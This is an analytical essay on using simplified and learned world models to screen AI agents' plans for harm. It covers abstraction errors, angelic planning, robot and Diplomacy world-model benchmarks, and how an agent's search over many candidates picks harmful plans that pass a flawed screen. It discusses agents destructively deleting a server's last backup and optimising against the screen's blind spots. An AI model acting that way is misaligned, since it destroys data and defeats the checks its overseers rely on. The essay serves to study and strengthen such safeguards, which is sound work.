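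Suppose a database restart takes one minute 95% of the time and hangs for forty minutes the other 5%. The model predicts one minute, but the average is just under three. If the agent restarts the database once a night for ten nights, the screen passes the plan every night, yet the chance that at least one restart hangs is about 40%. The model can also overestimate. If an upgrade takes six minutes in 60% of cases and one minute in the rest, the model predicts six minutes and the screen rejects the upgrade, though the average is four.

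Rare outcomes are often the harmful ones, so this simplification probably hides more harm than it falsely predicts. But that is only a tendency, so a rejection doesn't prove that the plan is harmful.

Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, use a driving puzzle that shows how leaving out an outcome can make a risky plan look better than a safe one. Any leg of a journey can end with a flat tyre, and only some locations have a spare. The shortest route has two legs and passes through a location without a spare. The route on which the driver always has a spare at hand has four legs. If a model keeps only the outcome "no flat tyre", both routes succeed and the short one looks better. The long route is a strong plan, but Banihashemi and colleagues call the short one a weak plan because it works only if the driver doesn't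 get a flat tyre where there is no spare.

### Leaving out other actors

Many models, like Weld and Etzioni's, assume that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. This assumption can cause errors in either direction about both goals and harms, because other actors can cause damage or prevent it. On the server, a nightly job may write a fresh backup just after the agent deletes the old ones, so a model that omits the job overstates the harm. A model that omits other administrators understates the harm if one of them has already deleted the second backup that the plan relies on.

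If a model leaves out other actors, a designer can make the direction of its errors known by replacing them with an actor who always does the worst or always helps. Chen (2019), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis I*, a set of lecture slides on robot safety, groups wind and other agents together as a disturbance and assumes that the disturbance does its worst, which gives a pessimistic bound. An optimistic bound would require actors who always help. On the server, that means assuming that somebody else always keeps a copy of everything, so the screen would never reject a deletion.

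### The simplifications compared

| Simplification | Optimistic about | Pessimistic about | No fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring deletions | Goals that require facts to be present; harms that consist of a missing fact | Harms that consist of a fact being present | Both, if a precondition requires a fact to be absent |
| Dropping preconditions | Goals, if success requires every step to run | Harms that count at any step, if the agent stops at the first failure | Harms, if the agent carries on after a failure |
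| Merging states and keeping every outcome | Goals on the best run; harms on the mildest run | Goals and harms on the worst run | Both, if one member stands for the whole group |
| Cutting the horizon | Harms that add up or count at any step | Goals that count once reached | Anything that counts only at the end |
| Keeping the likeliest outcome | Goals and harms, compared with the worst run | Goals and harms, compared with the best run | Both, compared with the average or the actual result |
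| Leaving out other actors | | | Goals and harms |

Most real models combine several of these simplifications. The direction of the combined error is known if each simplification errs the same way about the same harm, and if the argument for each one's direction still holds in a model that already contains the others. A model that ignores deletions and cuts the horizon can err either way about "the customer file is public", because ignoring deletions overstates that harm and cutting the horizon understates it.

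### Angelic planning and the three verdicts

A model can also leave out how the agent will carry out a step. Wolfe, Marthi and Russell, in *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, list the decisions behind a robot that tidies a room, from which object to put away next down to how much effort to apply at each joint. An agent may submit a plan after making only the decisions at the top of such a list. On the server, it might propose to "clear the backup folder" before choosing which files to delete.

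Marthi, Russell and Wolfe introduced angelic planning in 2007 to judge steps of this kind. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* describes the aim as identifying whether a high-level plan works without first considering its low-level implementations. Planning researchers call uncertainty "angelic" when the agent can resolve it in whatever way suits its purpose, and "demonic" when the environment resolves it, so that the agent must prepare for every outcome.

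Let $R$ be the set of situations that the agent could bring about by carrying out an abstract step in one way or another. Computing $R$ exactly would mean working through every implementation, so the planner uses two approximations:

$$R^- \subseteq R \subseteq R^+.$$

The optimistic description, $R^+$, includes every situation the agent could bring about and possibly others. The pessimistic description, $R^-$, includes only situations the agent can certainly bring about. If $R^+$ contains no situation that meets the goal, no implementation of the plan works, so the planner rejects it. If $R^-$ contains one, some implementation works, so the planner accepts the plan without looking at the details. If neither holds, the planner replaces an abstract step with more detailed ones and checks again.

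A screen can apply the same three verdicts to harm, but accepting a plan requires more care. Suppose the agent could clear the folder by deleting everything, deleting all but the newest backup, or moving everything to cloud storage. The designer isn't sure the cloud account has room, so $R^+$ contains all three results and $R^-$ contains only the first two. One result in $R^-$ is harmless because the newest backup survives, so the angelic verdict is to accept.

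That verdict shows only that a harmless way of clearing the folder exists. In ordinary planning this is enough, because the program that finds the good implementation also executes it. A screen doesn't control what the agent does next, and the agent may delete everything. The screen can return the harmless implementation with its verdict and require the agent to use it. Otherwise it should accept only if every situation in $R^+$ is harmless. "Clear the backup folder" fails this stricter test, and would fail it even with a better model, because deleting everything is one of the options. To pass, the agent has to specify which files it will delete.

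Banihashemi and colleagues prove a related result for environments that the agent doesn't fully control. If the agent has a strong plan in the abstract model, it also has a detailed version that works whatever the environment does, provided that it can always complete each abstract action. A restart that can hang forever, for example, breaks this condition.

### A search that refines only where it must

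*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* uses these verdicts to search for the lowest-cost plan. Each abstract step has a lower and an upper bound on its cost. As long as every step is certain to end where the next one can start, adding the steps' lower bounds gives the lower bound for the sequence, and adding their upper bounds gives the upper bound.

1. It starts with a single abstract step, Act, which stands for every possible plan.
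2. It takes the plan with the lowest lower bound from the queue. If it has already found a fully detailed plan that costs no more than this bound, it stops and returns that plan.
3. Otherwise it picks one abstract step in the plan and replaces it with each of its refinements in turn.
4. It computes bounds for the new plans, discards any that can't reach the goal or can't beat a plan it already has, and puts the rest in the queue.

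The guarantee requires the abstraction to be admissible. This means that every detailed plan an abstract step stands for must also belong to one of the step's refinements, so that refining never loses a plan, and that the true cost must always lie between the two bounds. The search returns an optimal plan in finite time if the abstraction is admissible, some plan reaches the goal, and every step has a lower bound above zero. Marthi and colleagues had earlier proved the weaker result that no refinement of the top-level step beats the plan the search returns. With an admissible abstraction, no other sequence of the available low-level actions beats it either.

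In one test problem, six doors block a robot's way, and each door opens only when the robot presses a particular switch. The robot could press the switches in 720 different orders. The planner first uses a relaxed model, which leaves out collisions and other geometry, to establish quickly that the robot must press all six. It then computes the shortest network of lines that connects the switches. The length of this network is a lower bound on the distance the robot must travel, and it is much easier to compute than the best order. With abstractions like this one, the planner found near-optimal plans in problems with $10^{13}$ states.

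A screen could run the same search with harm in place of cost, to find the least harmful way of carrying out an abstract plan. The guarantee requires that refining not lose any plan, so the designer has to list every way the agent could carry out "clear the backup folder", which is hard if the agent can write its own scripts. The guarantee also requires lower bounds above zero, but most steps on a server do no harm, so their lower bounds are zero. The search can then keep extending a plan that loops without adding harm. The paper has a variant that sets such plans aside until a later refinement breaks the loop.

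### Adding back only the detail that a wrong verdict needed

While angelic planning adds detail to the plan, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement adds detail to the model. Edmund Clarke and colleagues published it in 2000 as a way to check hardware and software designs. It starts with a coarse model that allows everything the real system can do and more. If no run of the coarse model breaks the rule being checked, no run of the real system does either, and the check is finished. If some run does break the rule, a program replays it in the detailed model. If the replay succeeds, the fault is real. Otherwise, the program finds the step that the detailed model doesn't allow, adds just enough detail to the coarse model to exclude that run, and repeats the check. For a system with finitely many states, this must end, because each round splits at least one group of states that the coarse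 model had merged.

A coarse model of the server that leaves out file permissions predicts that the agent's plan could destroy the last backup. Replaying the plan on a copy of the server shows that the deletion fails because the backup folder is read-only. The designer then adds one variable to the model, whether that folder is read-only, and still leaves out the permissions of every other file.

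*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) gives an example in which an abstract model wrongly allows a route because it lacks one fact. A shipment has to travel from a warehouse to a café, and priority shipments are not allowed on route B. The abstract model doesn't record whether this shipment has priority, so it treats route B as possible. In the detailed model, a shipment has priority if the weather is bad or if it is an express shipment, and this one is express. Adding the shipment's priority status to the abstract model rules out route B, and the model can still leave out individual roads, closures and signatures.

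Clarke's method suits a pessimistic screen, because each rejection comes with a predicted harmful run that someone can replay. An optimistic screen errs by passing harmful plans, and it produces no such run when it passes a plan. The designer therefore learns of the mistake only from a fuller simulation or a real accident. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, a designer would know to add to the model the storage volume that holds each backup.

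Adding detail can also make the direction of a model's errors uncertain, even while it makes the model more accurate. Suppose a model ignores all deletions and so never predicts the loss of a backup. After the model passes a harmful plan, the designer adds the deletion of backup files but not the nightly job that writes new ones. The model now catches many more harmful plans. But if the constraint requires a backup only at the end of the plan, the model also rejects plans in which the nightly job would have replaced the backup by then, so its rejections are no longer certain to be correct. The designer therefore has to prove the bound again after each refinement.

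### Planners that search by relaxation

Capable planners may themselves use simplified models to search for plans. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, describes people doing this in *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*. Someone planning a holiday visit books flights before thinking about how to get to the airport. Wentworth calls a constraint "taut" if it is hard to satisfy and "slack" if the planner can easily satisfy it later. The traveller ignores the slack constraints at first, solves the simpler problem, and then adjusts the plan to satisfy them. This saves much of the search because each taut constraint usually involves only a few of the plan's many choices.

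Wentworth and others expect trained AI systems to search in a similar way. They argue that training favours compact procedures, and that one general procedure for finding shortcuts by dropping constraints takes up less of a network than many special-purpose ones. Conventional planning programs search by relaxation because people wrote them to, as in the door puzzle. For trained networks, the claim rests on a plausible argument, not on experiments. Alex Turner's *Problem relaxation as a tactic* recommends the method to human researchers and warns them to keep part of the difficulty when they simplify, but it offers no evidence about how a language model plans.

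If the claim is right, safety constraints are likely to be among the first that an agent drops, because they are slack on most days. Most servers have a backup somewhere else, so an agent that ignores the backup constraint while looking for disk space will usually find a plan that satisfies it anyway. When the old folder holds the only backup, the constraint is taut, and the agent discovers this only after building its plan around deleting that folder. Wentworth's traveller makes the same mistake by turning up at the airport on 22 December and asking what flights are available. Wentworth notes that a planner who wrongly drops a taut constraint may have to scrap much of the plan, spend a lot of resources, or fail.

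A reader's comment on Wentworth's essay suggests that things outside the taut constraints get neglected. People choose flights by place, time and price, so airlines have little reason to improve the wifi. By analogy, an agent that drops the backup constraint ignores the backups, and whether they survive depends on chance. Even a crude screen can catch harm caused by this kind of neglect, as long as the screen's model includes the neglected facts.

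This is another reason not to let the agent and its screen share a model. The most useful facts for a screen to keep are those a planner would drop first, often because they rarely matter, such as whether anyone has tested restoring from a backup.

It also helps to tell the agent about the constraints before it starts planning. Wentworth advises tackling the hardest part of a problem first, because solutions to the easy parts often have to be discarded once the hard part is understood. An agent that knows from the start that this server has only one backup can treat the constraint as binding and look for flexibility elsewhere. If it learns of the constraint only when the screen rejects its plan, patching the plan will usually take less work than starting again, and the patch may do no more than the screen's model requires.

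## In which direction do learned world models err?

Researchers can find out which way a learned world model errs only by comparing its predictions with real outcomes. With delete relaxation or a short horizon, a designer can derive the direction of error from what the model omits. The comparison with outcomes shows only a tendency, which is much weaker than a bound.

Let $e(p) = L_M(p) - L_W(p)$ be the model's error on plan $p$. An optimistic bound requires $e(p) \le 0$ for every plan in a class. Optimism bias requires only that the average over some collection of $n$ plans is below zero:

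$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(p_i) < 0.$$

Suppose a model understates the downtime of 80 server plans by three minutes each and overstates that of 20 others by four. Its average error is −1.6 minutes, so it is optimistic on average. But if it predicts six minutes for one of the 20 and the screen rejects the plan, the rejection is wrong, because the plan really takes two minutes, which is within the limit. If it predicts four minutes for one of the 80 and the screen passes the plan, the real downtime is seven minutes, which is over the limit. Neither a pass nor a rejection therefore proves whether a particular plan meets the limit.

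The average also depends on the mix of plans. With 50 plans of each kind, the same model would overstate downtime by half a minute on average, so it would count as pessimistic.

### MiraBench: do robot world models predict failure?

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests world models that use a picture of a scene and a description of a robot's actions to generate a video of what would follow. The test starts with actions that complete a task, such as putting an apple in a crate, alters them so that the task should fail, and checks whether the model still predicts success.

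Let $\hat{v}^-$ be the video that the model generates from the altered actions, and $v^{*-}$ what would really happen. $Y(v, g)$ is 1 if $v$ shows the robot achieving the goal $g$, and 0 if it doesn't. The model's optimism bias is

$$\mathrm{OB} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(\hat{v}^-, g) \mid Y(v^{*-}, g) = 0\,\right],$$

averaged over scenes, goals and alterations. It is the share of failing action sequences that the model shows succeeding. Yang and colleagues report the complement, $1 - \mathrm{OB}$, as failure preservation. If "harm" means failing at the task, OB is the share of harmful plans that a screen using this model would wrongly pass. The formula ignores actions that should succeed, so a model that predicted failure every time would get a perfect score.

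The alterations come in six kinds:

- **Weak grip:** the commands to the left hand are half as strong from 40% of the way through.
- **Premature release:** the left hand's commands fall to 2% of their normal strength while the robot is carrying the object.
- **Carry slip:** the hand runs ahead of the arm, so it opens before the arm arrives.
- **Contact oscillation:** both arms shake while the robot tries to take hold.
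- **Wrist tilt:** both wrists turn by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees.
- **Overshoot:** the left arm's movements are 30% larger during the approach, so the hand goes past the object.

Each task gets the weak grip, the premature release and one of the other four alterations. Yang and colleagues argue that under correct physics every alteration must make the task fail. They also note that there is often no real recording of the altered actions to compare with. A half-strength grip might still hold a light object, in which case a prediction of success would be right.

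The study covers 12 model configurations, six that take the robot's motor commands as numbers and six that take a description in words. "GR1" in a name means the model had further training on recordings of the GR-1, a humanoid robot. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B). "Tasks completed" is the share of unaltered tasks that the model shows succeeding, and "object consistency" measures how well the handled object keeps its shape, material, size and colour during the video.

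| Model | Input | Tasks completed (%) | Object consistency (%) | Failure preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14.0 | 21.3 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92.0 | 43.3 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18.0 | 38.7 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92.0 | 53.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68.0 | 30.5 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54.0 | 30.3 | 15.4 |
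| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76.0 | 10.3 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58.0 | 51.7 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92.0 | 65.2 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96.0 | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 70.0 | 77.2 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0 | 85.7 | 35.9 |

After further training on successful recordings, DreamDojo 2B showed normal tasks being completed 92% of the time, up from 14%, but its failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger DreamDojo model's failure preservation was 12.8%, compared with 48.7% for the 2B model before the further training. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly on successes improves normal performance without teaching a model what failure looks like, and that using a larger model doesn't fix this.

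The samples are small. Eleven of the twelve failure-preservation scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each is based on about 39 videos. If so, the drop after GR-1 training is from 19 videos to 9, and the drop with size is from 19 to 5. Chance alone would rarely produce either drop, but the two Cosmos-GR1 models that take commands differ by about one video.

### Why poor video can look like resistance to bias

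These scores come from a vision-language model, InternVL3-78B, which compares seven frames from near the end of the altered video with the same moments in the normal one. It labels each pair of frames "Same" if the handled object is in roughly the same place and state, and "Different" otherwise. The video counts as biased if most labels are "Same".

Under the standard instructions, the judge counts a missing object as "Different". If a poor model makes the apple dissolve halfway through the altered video, the judge therefore records a preserved failure, even though the model has predicted nothing about the weak grip. A model that produced an unrelated video every time would look almost free of bias.

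This complicates both DreamDojo results. DreamDojo 2B had the lowest object consistency of the models that take commands, and both the GR-1 training and the larger size improved it. Some of the drop in failure preservation may therefore come from steadier video, which gives the judge fewer accidental differences. Generating each normal video twice, with different random seeds, would show how often the judge answers "Different" when the actions haven't changed.

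"Same" doesn't always mean that the model predicted success, either. The larger DreamDojo model without GR-1 training completed only 18% of normal tasks, yet the judge counted 87% of its altered videos as biased. In many of those cases, the robot probably failed in both videos. The model ignored the change in the actions, which is a serious fault in a simulator, but it did not predict success.

Wan 2.1 has the best score, 87.2%, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, Yang and colleagues warn that the model's low bias in their pilot study may reflect videos too poor to show a recognisable success. The paper's accounts of that pilot also conflict. Happy Horse's bias is 35.7% in the table and 62.1% in the text, and Wan 2.1's video quality is the lowest of four models in one place and the best of three in another. Second, the models that take text have an easier test. Their instructions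 describe the fault, for example that the robot lets go of the apple before reaching the crate, so the model only has to illustrate it, whereas a model that takes motor commands has to predict that weaker finger movements will make the robot drop the apple.

Yang and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 294 videos, leaving out borderline cases, and the two agreed on 87.8%. Agreement was lowest for Happy Horse, at 75%, where the judge caught only a third of the videos that people had labelled biased. Happy Horse's 56.4% is therefore probably too high. The judge matched every human label for Wan 2.1, but people had labelled none of that model's videos biased, so the check doesn't show whether the judge would have caught a biased one.

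Even with these doubts, a faithful simulator would be unlikely to produce these scores. The four GR-1-trained models that take commands ignored the alteration in at least three-quarters of cases.

### Plans that succeed only inside the model

A robot arm usually works alone, but *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the result also depends on other people's decisions. One of its two test settings is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. A program can apply the rules to find the true result of any set of orders, so the researchers could check predictions about moves that nobody had made.

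Four language models served as world models. Two were small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, trained on records of past games. The other two, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, received only instructions. A game-playing program called DipNet played one country for ten phases from each of 500 starting positions. DipNet succeeded if its country finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories that players fight over) as it had at the start.

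The program played each game in the real rules engine, where it succeeded 65.0% of the time. It also played each game inside the world model, choosing its orders based on the boards the model predicted. The researchers then replayed those orders in the real engine, against opponents who responded to the true board. They did this twice, once giving the world model only the agent's own orders and once giving it every player's.

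| World model | Own orders only: success in model (%) | Same plans replayed (%) | All orders given: success in model (%) | Same plans replayed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8 | 41.2 | 55.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 42.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0 | 38.0 | 18.2 | 34.2 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 41.4 |

When the models couldn't see the other players' orders, all four overestimated how often the plans would succeed. With Qwen3-1.7B, 82.8% of plans succeeded in the model but 41.2% did on replay, so at least half of the plans that succeeded in the model must have failed on replay. DipNet hadn't picked these plans for their scores in the model; picking them that way would have added a further bias.

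The most likely explanation is that the models predict too little action by opponents. In phases where players' moves affect each other, no model beat a simple rule that carries out the agent's orders and assumes that everybody else does nothing. A model that makes this error leaves out attacks on the agent, so it predicts that the agent will keep its territory. Ni and colleagues also tested models on trades from Polymarket, a market for betting on future events, and found signs that the models predict too little change there too. Even when given every trader's orders, GPT-6-Luna predicted that the price would be unchanged after 24 hours in 45.4% of cases, but it was unchanged in only 3.6% of cases.

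When the models were given every player's orders, their optimism partly reversed. Success rates inside all four models fell below the 65.0% of real play, so the models made the game look harder than it was. The two Qwen models still slightly overestimated, by five percentage points, how often plans made inside them would succeed when replayed in the real game. This replay comparison matters more for screening, because a screen judges a particular plan. GPT-6-Luna was pessimistic by both comparisons, partly because it often produced an invalid board, which ended the game as a failure.

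The direction of the error changed with the information the model received, although the game and the base models were the same. A developer who measures which way a model errs with one set of inputs can't assume that it will err the same way with another.

### Where the bias comes from

One cause is that the training data contain few failures. People who record robot demonstrations mostly keep the successful ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on them predicts roughly as

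$$p(\hat{v} \mid o, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\hat{v} \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\hat{v} \mid o, a),$$

where $o$ is the starting scene and $a$ the actions. The first factor is what usually follows from a scene like this one, and the second is whatever the model has learned about these particular actions. If a robot reaching for an apple has nearly always ended with the apple in the crate, the first factor is strong and can drown out a weak grip. In the same way, a model trained on a thousand successful database restarts would have little reason to predict that the next one will hang. Yang and colleagues offer the formula as a hypothesis. The scores after GR-1 training fit it, subject to the doubts about video quality.

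*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps failed runs in its world model's training data. The model reads a machine-learning program and predicts its terminal output, including error messages. Of the 497,056 training programs, 52.3% crashed and 7.0% timed out. Ko and colleagues reason that a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where an agent most needs a correct prediction. On 1,700 new programs, the model predicted the outcome correctly for 95.6% of clean runs, 83.7% of crashes and 61.7% of timeouts and interruptions. These figures don't show how much keeping the failures helped, because they come from a single model trained on the mixed data.

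Learned models also err when they lack a variable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path. They distinguish information sufficient for the task from information sufficient for safety, because two situations can yield the same reward and still differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. Training a model to predict reward does not require it to retain that fact.

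When a variable is missing, a learned model's predictions reflect what was usual in its data. Suppose that 95% of the servers in its logs had a second backup elsewhere, and that the model has no information about whether this one does. A well-calibrated model would give a 5% chance that deleting the backup folder destroys the last backup. That estimate is right on average, but it is far too low for servers without a second backup and slightly too high for the rest. If second backups had been rare in the logs, the model would have greatly overestimated the risk for servers that had one.

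The bias grows if the model then predicts only one outcome. The 5% becomes "no harm" for every server. Training a network to minimise squared error doesn't solve this, because the network then predicts an average. For the restart that usually takes one minute but sometimes hangs for forty, it would predict about three minutes, which is under the five-minute limit even though no restart takes that long. Ni and colleagues recommend that an agent plan against a range of possible moves by the other players, each with a probability, rather than a single prediction. Sampling many outcomes from a model helps only if the model gives failures a realistic probability.

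Errors also build up when each prediction starts from the previous one. Given all orders, Qwen3-8B predicted the fifth board exactly in 68.8% of cases when it started from the true fourth board, but in only 13.2% when it built on its own predictions from the beginning. Five steps with independent errors and a 68.8% chance of success at each would give about 15%, so independent errors alone would produce most of the drop.

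Accumulated error is much larger when the model must also predict what others will do. On a more lenient score, which gives credit for each correctly placed unit, the model building on its own predictions scored 94.1% at the fifth step when given all orders, but 55.4% when given only the agent's orders. Accumulated error can make a model either pessimistic or optimistic. It made GPT-6-Luna pessimistic because an invalid board counted as a failure, but a model that drifts toward the harmless situations that fill its training data would become optimistic.

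Finally, a model may make wrong assumptions about the system it is predicting, as the PocketOS agent did. To limit such mistakes, Ko and colleagues give their model the program along with the installed packages and their versions, a summary of the data files, and the time limit. It still did worst on timeouts, which depend on how fast a program runs and can't be read directly from the code. On three tasks absent from its training data, its predicted output matched the real one for 53.3% of programs, compared with 77.9% on familiar tasks.

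A model may not use local facts even when they are in its prompt. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a general coding model that Ko and colleagues used for comparison, received the same package list. For the 38 programs that failed with an import error, its predicted output matched the real one only 8.8% of the time.

### Models that warn too often

Learned models can also predict errors that don't occur. Ko and colleagues' test set included 525 programs that ran without an exception. MLE-World correctly predicted "no exception" for 95.6% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had instructions but no special training, did so for 59.6%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next for 43.2%. Qwen3-Coder-Next always gave an answer, so it predicted an error for more than half of these programs. A small part of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from answers that were cut off or lacked the required field.

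A screen that used Qwen3-Coder-Next to block failing programs would therefore reject most of the working ones. It could still let many failing programs through. The published scores don't show how many, because predicting the wrong type of error counts the same as missing the crash.

The Diplomacy models also predicted effects that didn't occur. Ni and colleagues replaced the agent's orders with alternatives and selected the cases where the true next board stayed the same. Qwen3-8B wrongly predicted a change in 59.6% of these cases when given only the agent's orders, and in 29.4% when given all orders. GPT-6-Sol's rate instead rose from 40.4% to 83.3% when it was given all orders. Part of that is noise, since GPT-6-Sol gave consistent predictions in only 3 of 17 groups of repeated, identical instructions. Such noise would cause a screen to make false rejections whenever the wrongly predicted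 change was harmful.

The same model can make both errors. Given MiraBench's unaltered actions, which complete the task in reality, DreamDojo 2B showed the task succeeding only 14% of the time. A screen that rejected actions when the model showed failure would have rejected 86% of these good actions. It would also have missed about half of the alterations that should have changed the result.

### Optimism about success and optimism about harm

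None of these experiments measured harm. MiraBench measured whether a robot completes its task, the Diplomacy experiment measured whether a player keeps its territory, and MLE-World measured whether a program runs and what it prints. How far their results apply to harm depends on how the harm relates to the task.

Sometimes the task failure is itself the harm. If the apple were a glass bottle, dropping it would both fail the task and break the bottle, so a model that never predicts the drop would be too optimistic about both success and safety. The same is true of a model that never predicts that a database restart will hang.

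In other cases, the harm is a side effect of an action that works. A learned model that predicts every step will succeed can then err in either direction, as a model without preconditions can. It overstates the harm if a server would have blocked a deletion, and understates it if a backup would have failed.

Training on failures, as Ko and colleagues did, addresses only harms that show up as failures. A command that deletes the last backup runs without an error, so it is logged as a clean run. The damage appears weeks later, when somebody tries to restore the database, and nothing in the log connects it to the deletion. A model trained on a million such logs, failed runs included, could predict crashes very well and still have learned that deleting backups is harmless.

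## What happens when the agent searches for plans that pass?

A screen's error rate is measured on a set of test plans, and an agent that searches for passing plans will submit different ones. A screen that misses 20% of the harmful plans in a test may miss nearly all of the harmful plans that an agent settles on after a hundred attempts. Wang and colleagues point out that when a planner uses a learned model, its search determines which parts of the model matter most. An error that affects one plan in a thousand can determine which plan the agent chooses, even though it barely changes the model's average error.

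A proven optimistic bound is less fragile because its rejections stay correct however the agent found the plan, as long as the search stays within the class the bound covers. But passing doesn't prove that a plan is safe, and the agent is searching for plans that pass.

### Choosing from a hundred candidates

Suppose the agent generates candidate plans for freeing disk space, and 5% of them are harmful. The screen misses 20% of the harmful plans and passes 95% of the harmless ones. Then 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of all candidates are harmful and pass, and 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% are harmless and pass. The harmful share of the passing plans is

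$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.9025} \approx 1.1\%.$$

That would be the risk if the agent chose a passing plan at random. But the agent chooses the plan that scores best on its task. Suppose that harmful shortcuts always score best, because deleting the whole backup folder frees more space than any careful alternative. The agent then chooses a harmful plan whenever at least one gets through the screen. With 100 candidates, the probability of that is

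$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

With the screen, the chance that the agent chooses a harmful plan is about 10% when it searches 10 candidates, and a harmful choice is almost certain with 1,000. Without any screen, an agent searching 100 candidates would choose a harmful plan 99% of the time, so the screen still helps, though much less than the 1.1% figure suggests.

The same formula explains why repeated sampling is useful. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses it to calculate the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts at a problem is correct. More attempts make the agent more likely to find a rare good answer, but also more likely to find a rare harmful plan that passes.

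The 63% figure assumes, among other things, that harmful plans always outscore harmless ones on the task. If harm were unrelated to the task score, the chosen plan would be harmful only 1.1% of the time, however many candidates the agent drew. If a tenth of the harmful plans beat every harmless one and the rest scored like ordinary plans, the figure would be about 10%.

Another assumption is that the screen's misses are independent. Suppose instead that the screen misses every harmful plan on a fifth of servers, because their backups are somewhere its model doesn't cover, and misses none on the others. A test across many servers would still show a miss rate of 20%. The agent would choose a harmful plan about 20% of the time overall, less than the 63% above, but 99% of the time on the affected servers. Running the screen again on the same plan wouldn't help on those servers, because its model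 still wouldn't cover the place where the backups are.

Selection can be unreliable even when a checker's errors are random. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small language model answered 512 grade-school maths questions 32 times each, and a grader then picked one answer per question. With a perfect grader, the chosen answer was right for 77.2% of questions. Reversing 10% of the grader's verdicts at random lowered this to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%. So a grader that was right about 90% of single answers picked a right answer only about half the time, partly because most of the available answers were wrong. A grader that checked only the format of an answer scored 21.3%, about the same as not selecting at all. It measured a real property of the answers but not their correctness, just as a screen might count backup files without checking whether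 they work.

### The optimizer's curse

So far the screen has only passed or rejected plans. Many models also estimate a quantity, such as minutes of downtime, and an agent can search for the plan with the best estimate. Smith and Winkler (*The Optimizer's Curse*, 2006) showed that the option with the best estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates have no bias.

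Suppose $n$ plans all have the same true value $\mu$, and the model predicts $V_i = \mu + \sigma Z_i$ for plan $i$, where the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the typical size of an error. Each prediction is right on average. The highest prediction is $\mu + \sigma \max_i Z_i$. The chance that all $n$ draws are below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance for one draw. Differentiating gives the distribution of the maximum, and averaging over it gives the expected overrating:

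$$\sigma M_n, \qquad M_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \; n\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\varphi(z)\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. $M_n$ is about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. It grows slowly: *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on choosing the best of many language-model outputs, gives the ceiling $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$.

When the model predicts harm, the best-looking plan is the one with the lowest prediction, so the error has the opposite sign. Suppose every candidate plan would actually take the database offline for six minutes, one minute more than the administrator allows, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of one minute.

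| Candidates | Error in the best-looking plan's prediction (standard deviations) | Its predicted downtime (minutes) | Chance that it passes the five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.8 | Over 99.9% |

All of these plans break the limit. If an agent submits the best-looking of 100, that plan will nearly always pass the screen, with an apparent margin of a minute and a half.

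The normal distribution and the equal true values make the arithmetic easy, but the curse doesn't depend on them. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $i^*$ be the plan with the highest prediction and $j$ the plan that is really best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j.$$

The first step holds because no plan's true value exceeds $\mu_j$, and the second because no prediction exceeds $V_{i^*}$. If the predictions are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the first expression averages zero or more. If the model already overestimates plans' values, that bias adds to the one from choosing the plan with the highest prediction.

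The size of the effect depends on how different the plans are. If one plan is clearly the best, the model usually picks it, and little of its lead is due to luck. Smith and Winkler originally overstated this protection because of a mistake in their simulation, which they corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. When the values are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05.

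The effect is smaller when the model's errors are shared across plans. If the model understates the length of every restart by two minutes, choosing among plans with one restart each doesn't add to the error. The administrator still faces a restart two minutes longer than the model predicts, whichever plan is chosen.

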